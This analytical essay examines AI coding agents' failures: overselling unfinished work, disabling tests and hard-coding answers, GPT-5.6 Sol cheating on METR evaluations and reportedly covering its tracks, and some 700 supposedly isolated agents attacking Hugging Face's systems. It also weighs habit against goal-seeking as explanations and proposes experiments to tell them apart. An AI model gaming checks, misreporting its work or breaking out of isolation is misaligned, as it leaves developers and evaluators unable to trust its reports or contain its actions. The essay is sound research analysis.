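The evasion rate depends on how many sessions had a check that the agent could evade. If only one session in ten included a review rule that the agent could break, an overall rate of 1.9% would mean that evasion occurred in 19% of the sessions with such a rule. One user accounted for almost half of the severe evasion cases, possibly because that user's projects had unusually explicit review rules. Without those cases, the overall rate would be about 1%, provided that the user contributed few of the sessions. Neither overall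 rate is a safe estimate for the online shop until the developer knows how her review rules compare with those in the recorded sessions.

Both counts use SWE-chat, a collection of logs from developers who agreed to make them public, so they are not independent evidence either. Tang and colleagues' other logs also come from public projects. These collections leave out companies' private projects, though the 8,600-session study also includes some of its team's internal work.

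Some patterns may still help with forecasting. Tang and colleagues found that when a session had a breakdown, the next session in the same project also had one 51.9% of the time, compared with 33.6% when the earlier session had none. A developer can use this pattern without deciding what the agent wants. The difference may come from the agent, a difficult project, or a developer who complains more readily than others, and it would improve the forecast in each case.

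Breakdowns per user message fell between February 2025 and April 2026, but inaccurate reports and violated constraints made up a growing share of those that remained. These two kinds of breakdown did not necessarily become more common, since the total was shrinking. Tang and colleagues suggest that training may reward working code more effectively than honest reports. This is a design-stance explanation. If it is right, agents should learn to program better before they learn to describe their work accurately.

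### Overselling on long, difficult tasks

Ryan Greenblatt's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026) describes his experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. On large, loosely specified tasks, Opus 4.5 often left out the harder parts and then claimed to have finished. When he asked it to reproduce a published research result and try some variations, it skipped substantial parts of the project without saying so. On very hard tasks that ran for a long time unsupervised, agents often cheated and didn't make this clear in their reports.

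Greenblatt found that having a second AI review the work helped, but the reviewer sometimes believed misleading reports, occasionally even when he had told it to look for the kind of cheating that had occurred. The session counts depend on AI judges, which could be misled in the same way, although they read the log as well as the agent's report.

Greenblatt calls the models' behavior "misaligned", but he has not seen Anthropic's models lie in a direct and obviously intentional way. When he asked whether the model had carried out all of his instructions, it typically admitted right away that it hadn't. Under the conditions for concealment, this makes hiding less plausible, though it doesn't show how the model would have answered if the admission had put it at a disadvantage.

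He calls the general tendency "apparent-success-seeking", meaning that the model tries to look as if it has done well, possibly at the expense of other aims. He suspects that most of the behavior comes from a "kludge" of motivations rather than a single want, and that training reinforced these motivations because graders rewarded hard-to-check work for looking good. His explanation thus uses the language of the intentional stance to describe something like a collection of trained habits.

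For work like his, Greenblatt also gave a probability of about 70% that the problem would become much smaller within a year and about 45% that it would virtually disappear. He thought it very likely to persist on tasks where even experts have trouble checking the result. This last forecast follows from his explanation, since training would keep rewarding apparent success wherever graders can't distinguish it from real success. The expected decline depends more on how hard companies try to fix the problem, so it would be weak evidence about whether apparent-success-seeking describes the agents well.

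He cautions that his use is unusual. He often gives agents difficult, loosely defined work and leaves them to run unattended, and he expects fewer problems when a developer works closely with an agent on ordinary programming. His report is good evidence that the behavior occurs, but it can't show how often because it doesn't give the number of runs.

### Habits in ordinary use, goal pursuit under grading

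A critic who regularly uses GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 has seen similar faults and finds them just as irritating, but thinks they are trained habits rather than attempts to appear successful. When the critic tells Claude that one of its stylistic tics has the wrong effect, Claude can agree, explain accurately why, and then repeat it. The critic argues that a model using the tic to please its reader would stop once it learned this. The critic thinks overselling is a habit too, because it continues after users have made clear that they dislike it.

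Hacking in graded settings looks different because an agent trying to get a high score on a difficult evaluation may attempt one shortcut, notice that it failed, and use what it learned to find another. The critic classifies this as goal pursuit because the agent changes its actions while working toward the same outcome.

The critic also reports that Sol has never clearly cheated on the critic's own work, even in coding tasks where it could have changed the tests. An agent that pursued a high score everywhere would be nearly useless for such work, since it would waste time looking for graders and answer keys that don't exist. The critic hypothesizes that models recognize tasks that resemble graded exercises and behave differently in them. In some informal trials, which the critic describes as anecdotal, Claude models exploited flaws in a numerical score when told to raise it. They came closer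 to what the critic wanted when they read the same criteria as background, without a score.

If a model keeps overselling after the user objects, it is probably not trying to please that user, but this persistence doesn't show that overselling is a habit. The model could still be trying to satisfy an imagined grader that looks only for a confident summary. The critic acknowledges that such a grader would ignore the user's annoyance. To show that overselling is a habit, one would have to convince the model that no grader rewards it any longer, and then see whether it continued.

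Greenblatt's Redwood Research post also gives slight evidence that models adapt to their audience. He writes that models often made excuses when an AI reviewer pointed out unfinished work, but responded much more readily when a human user merely hinted at it. A single fixed habit wouldn't explain this difference, although a model could have learned a separate habit for each kind of reader.

### Replies about graders, autonomy and difficulty

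One reply to the critic is that models do adapt to what they believe a grader wants, as OpenAI describes in its account of the planted-belief experiments. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* gives a simpler example, in which a model in training could find a hint about how its work would be scored. The model exploited the hint when the field was named something like "reward", but not when the name suggested something to avoid, such as "cost" or "loss". As training went on, it also increasingly exploited fields named "score" or "grade". A habit of following any conspicuous hint wouldn't produce this pattern.

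The critic accepts that models adapt in this way but disputes how far the evidence extends. These experiments mostly used tasks that look as if somebody will grade them, so they don't show that the same pursuit of a grader's approval explains an unfinished job or an exaggerated summary in ordinary use.

Another reply is that graded tasks differ from ordinary ones in more than appearance. Agents in training and evaluations tend to work for a long time with nobody watching, while many developers check an agent's work every few minutes. Greenblatt's long, unsupervised runs resemble training and evaluations, and the critic's conversations about software design resemble the work that developers check often. Run length and autonomy might explain why their experiences differ.

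One developer reports leaving an agent to work until a few hundred tests passed. After some hours the agent reported success, but it had disabled 15 tests and hard-coded answers for another 10. This happened in ordinary work, so such hacks aren't limited to formal evaluations. But an instruction to keep going until every test passes also makes a job look graded, so the case fits both explanations.

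Task difficulty also complicates the comparison. An agent may cheat mainly when it can't find an honest solution, and people tend to use their hardest tasks in evaluations or long unsupervised runs. A fair comparison would use the same tasks in each setting.

Developers generally delegate broader tasks to command-line agents than to those in code editors. Tang and colleagues found fewer breakdowns per user message in command-line sessions (0.051 compared with 0.132), but one message may start far more work there. Violated constraints made up about half of command-line breakdowns, compared with a third of those in editors. Breakdowns that caused damage also reached external systems more often in command-line sessions (7.8% of cases compared with 1.6%). Tang and colleagues caution that the two groups used different agents and worked on different tasks, so the way of working may not be the cause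 of these differences.

### A prediction that would separate the views

Researchers could vary appearance and autonomy separately. They would give the same model the same coding problems, sometimes with a scoreboard and sometimes as a request from a colleague. In some runs a person would check the work every few minutes, and in others nobody would until the end. The two mixed conditions are the informative ones:

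| Condition | If a graded appearance causes the hacking | If autonomy causes it |
|---|---|---|
| Looks graded, with frequent checks | Much hacking | Little hacking |
| Looks like an ordinary request, with no checks until the end | Little hacking | Much hacking |

Both factors could matter, in which case the researchers would have to estimate how much each contributes. Frequent checks would also catch some hacks before they took effect, so the researchers should count attempted hacks.

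This experiment would show when agents hack, but not whether their ordinary faults are habits. To test that, the researchers could tell half of the agents that the usual fault no longer brings any benefit. In an ordinary session, for instance, they could tell the agent that nobody will read its final message and that a program will inspect the files instead. An agent that oversells out of habit should keep writing confident summaries of unfinished work, while one that wants to appear successful should neglect the summary and put its effort into whatever the program inspects.

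In the graded-looking sessions, the prompt would include a notice that a particular shortcut won't affect the score. The critic would expect agents to drop the shortcut there, while agents in ordinary sessions keep overselling. Someone who thinks models pursue apparent success everywhere should expect a change in both settings. The result would depend on whether the agents believed the notice.

### How cheating distorted GPT-5.6 Sol's score

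METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI systems, ran into a related problem when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol before release. METR gives models software tasks and estimates a "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time. The length is how long the task takes a skilled person. In simplified form, METR fits a curve such as

$$\Pr(\text{success} \mid t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^k},$$

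where $t$ is the length of the task, $h$ is the time horizon, and $k$ describes how quickly success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. At $t = h$ the probability is one half.

To fit the curve, somebody has to decide whether each run succeeded. Sol's detected cheating rate was higher than that of any public model METR had tested with the same agent program. How METR treated the cheating changed the result enormously, according to R&D World:

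| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | About 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours |

METR did not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that excluding the cheating attempts also discarded data from some of the most informative tasks.

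A model's measured success rate depends on the rule for scoring cheating. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, fails three honestly and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% if the four cheating attempts are excluded, which leaves only six tasks.

The right way to score runs where Sol cheated depends on why it cheats, if the aim is to measure what it can do honestly. If it cheats only after failing to find an honest solution, counting those runs as failures is about right. If it takes any shortcut it notices, whether from habit or to save work, it could have solved some of those tasks honestly, and 11.3 hours is too low. Rerunning the tasks with the shortcuts removed would measure its honest performance directly.

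METR had access to Sol's raw reasoning traces, which can help identify cheating. METR disclosed that OpenAI had to review and approve METR's post before publication. Neither fact is enough to tell how often Sol would cheat at the online shop. The critic's experience suggests the rate could be much lower there, but one person's use is weak evidence of how much lower.

The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that Sol exploited faults in METR's test setup, obtained solutions it wasn't supposed to see, and "tried to cover its tracks". Investigators can establish the first two from logs because they are actions, but the third attributes a motive, so readers need to know whether the evidence meets the conditions for concealment or the model only left something out of its report.

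### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answer keys.

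Some commentators had assumed that the agents were after the answers. An agent that wanted a high score could seek either the answers or an understanding of the scorer, but the two aims lead to different behavior. An agent that wants the answers should stop once it has them, while one that wants to understand the scorer may leave available answers alone and keep investigating how the scoring works.

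METR examined the agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration, and all three can provide evidence of motive. The order in which an agent inspects things is useful evidence, particularly if it skips something it would want under the rival explanation. Reasoning traces may show what the agent expected to gain, though the stated reason may not have caused the action. Unlike private reasoning, messages between agents have recipients, so investigators can check whether anyone acted on them. If one agent asked for details of the scorer and others went looking for them, the request probably affected what happened, whatever the first agent's reasons were.

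It is harder to attribute one motive to all the agents. Some may have joined because another agent asked them to, without any interest in the scorer. Roughly 500 didn't join, and an explanation of the attack should also help predict which agents stayed out. A desire shared by all 1,200 agents can't predict that unless their beliefs or circumstances differed.

Both explanations METR compared attribute a want to the agent, one concerning the scorer and the other the answer keys. Even if METR is right about which want fits better, that doesn't rule out a trained habit of probing any system within reach, or a misunderstanding of which systems the evaluation covered. Both alternatives are plausible in a cybersecurity exercise, where attacking computers is close to the assigned work.

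Finding a motive after the event is easier than predicting one. Suppose that investigators consider ten wrong explanations, each with an independent 10% chance of fitting the record by luck. The chance that at least one of them fits is

$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 65\%.$$

The investigators in this example would often find one of the ten motives convincing even if all of them were wrong. A long record also gives them many details to search for ones that fit. The example leaves out reasons METR had for its conclusion, but a motive's fit with the events that suggested it is still weak evidence of how well it would predict new ones.

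Investigations also begin because something went wrong, so nobody would have reported on any agents in other evaluations that wanted just as much to understand the scorer but did nothing harmful. An investigator who studies only the attack can't estimate how often that motive leads to one, which a forecaster needs to know.

According to *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, detecting such failures always requires asking how a model would have behaved in different circumstances. Ward and colleagues' guarantee test suggests which changes to make in a closed copy of the evaluation with no access to outside systems:

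| What the evaluator gives the agents | If they want to understand the scorer | If they want the answers |
|---|---|---|
| A full explanation of the scoring | Fewer attempts to break the rules | About as many attempts |
| The answer key | About as many attempts | Fewer attempts |

An agent that wants only a high score might stop in both cases, because what it is given in either case could be enough to get one. The evaluators could add a third condition that guarantees every agent full marks. If the agents kept making attempts at the old rate in all three conditions, a habit or a misunderstanding of the rules would become a more likely explanation. METR's explanation would gain predictive support if its defenders recorded the prediction in the first row in advance and the agents then behaved as predicted.
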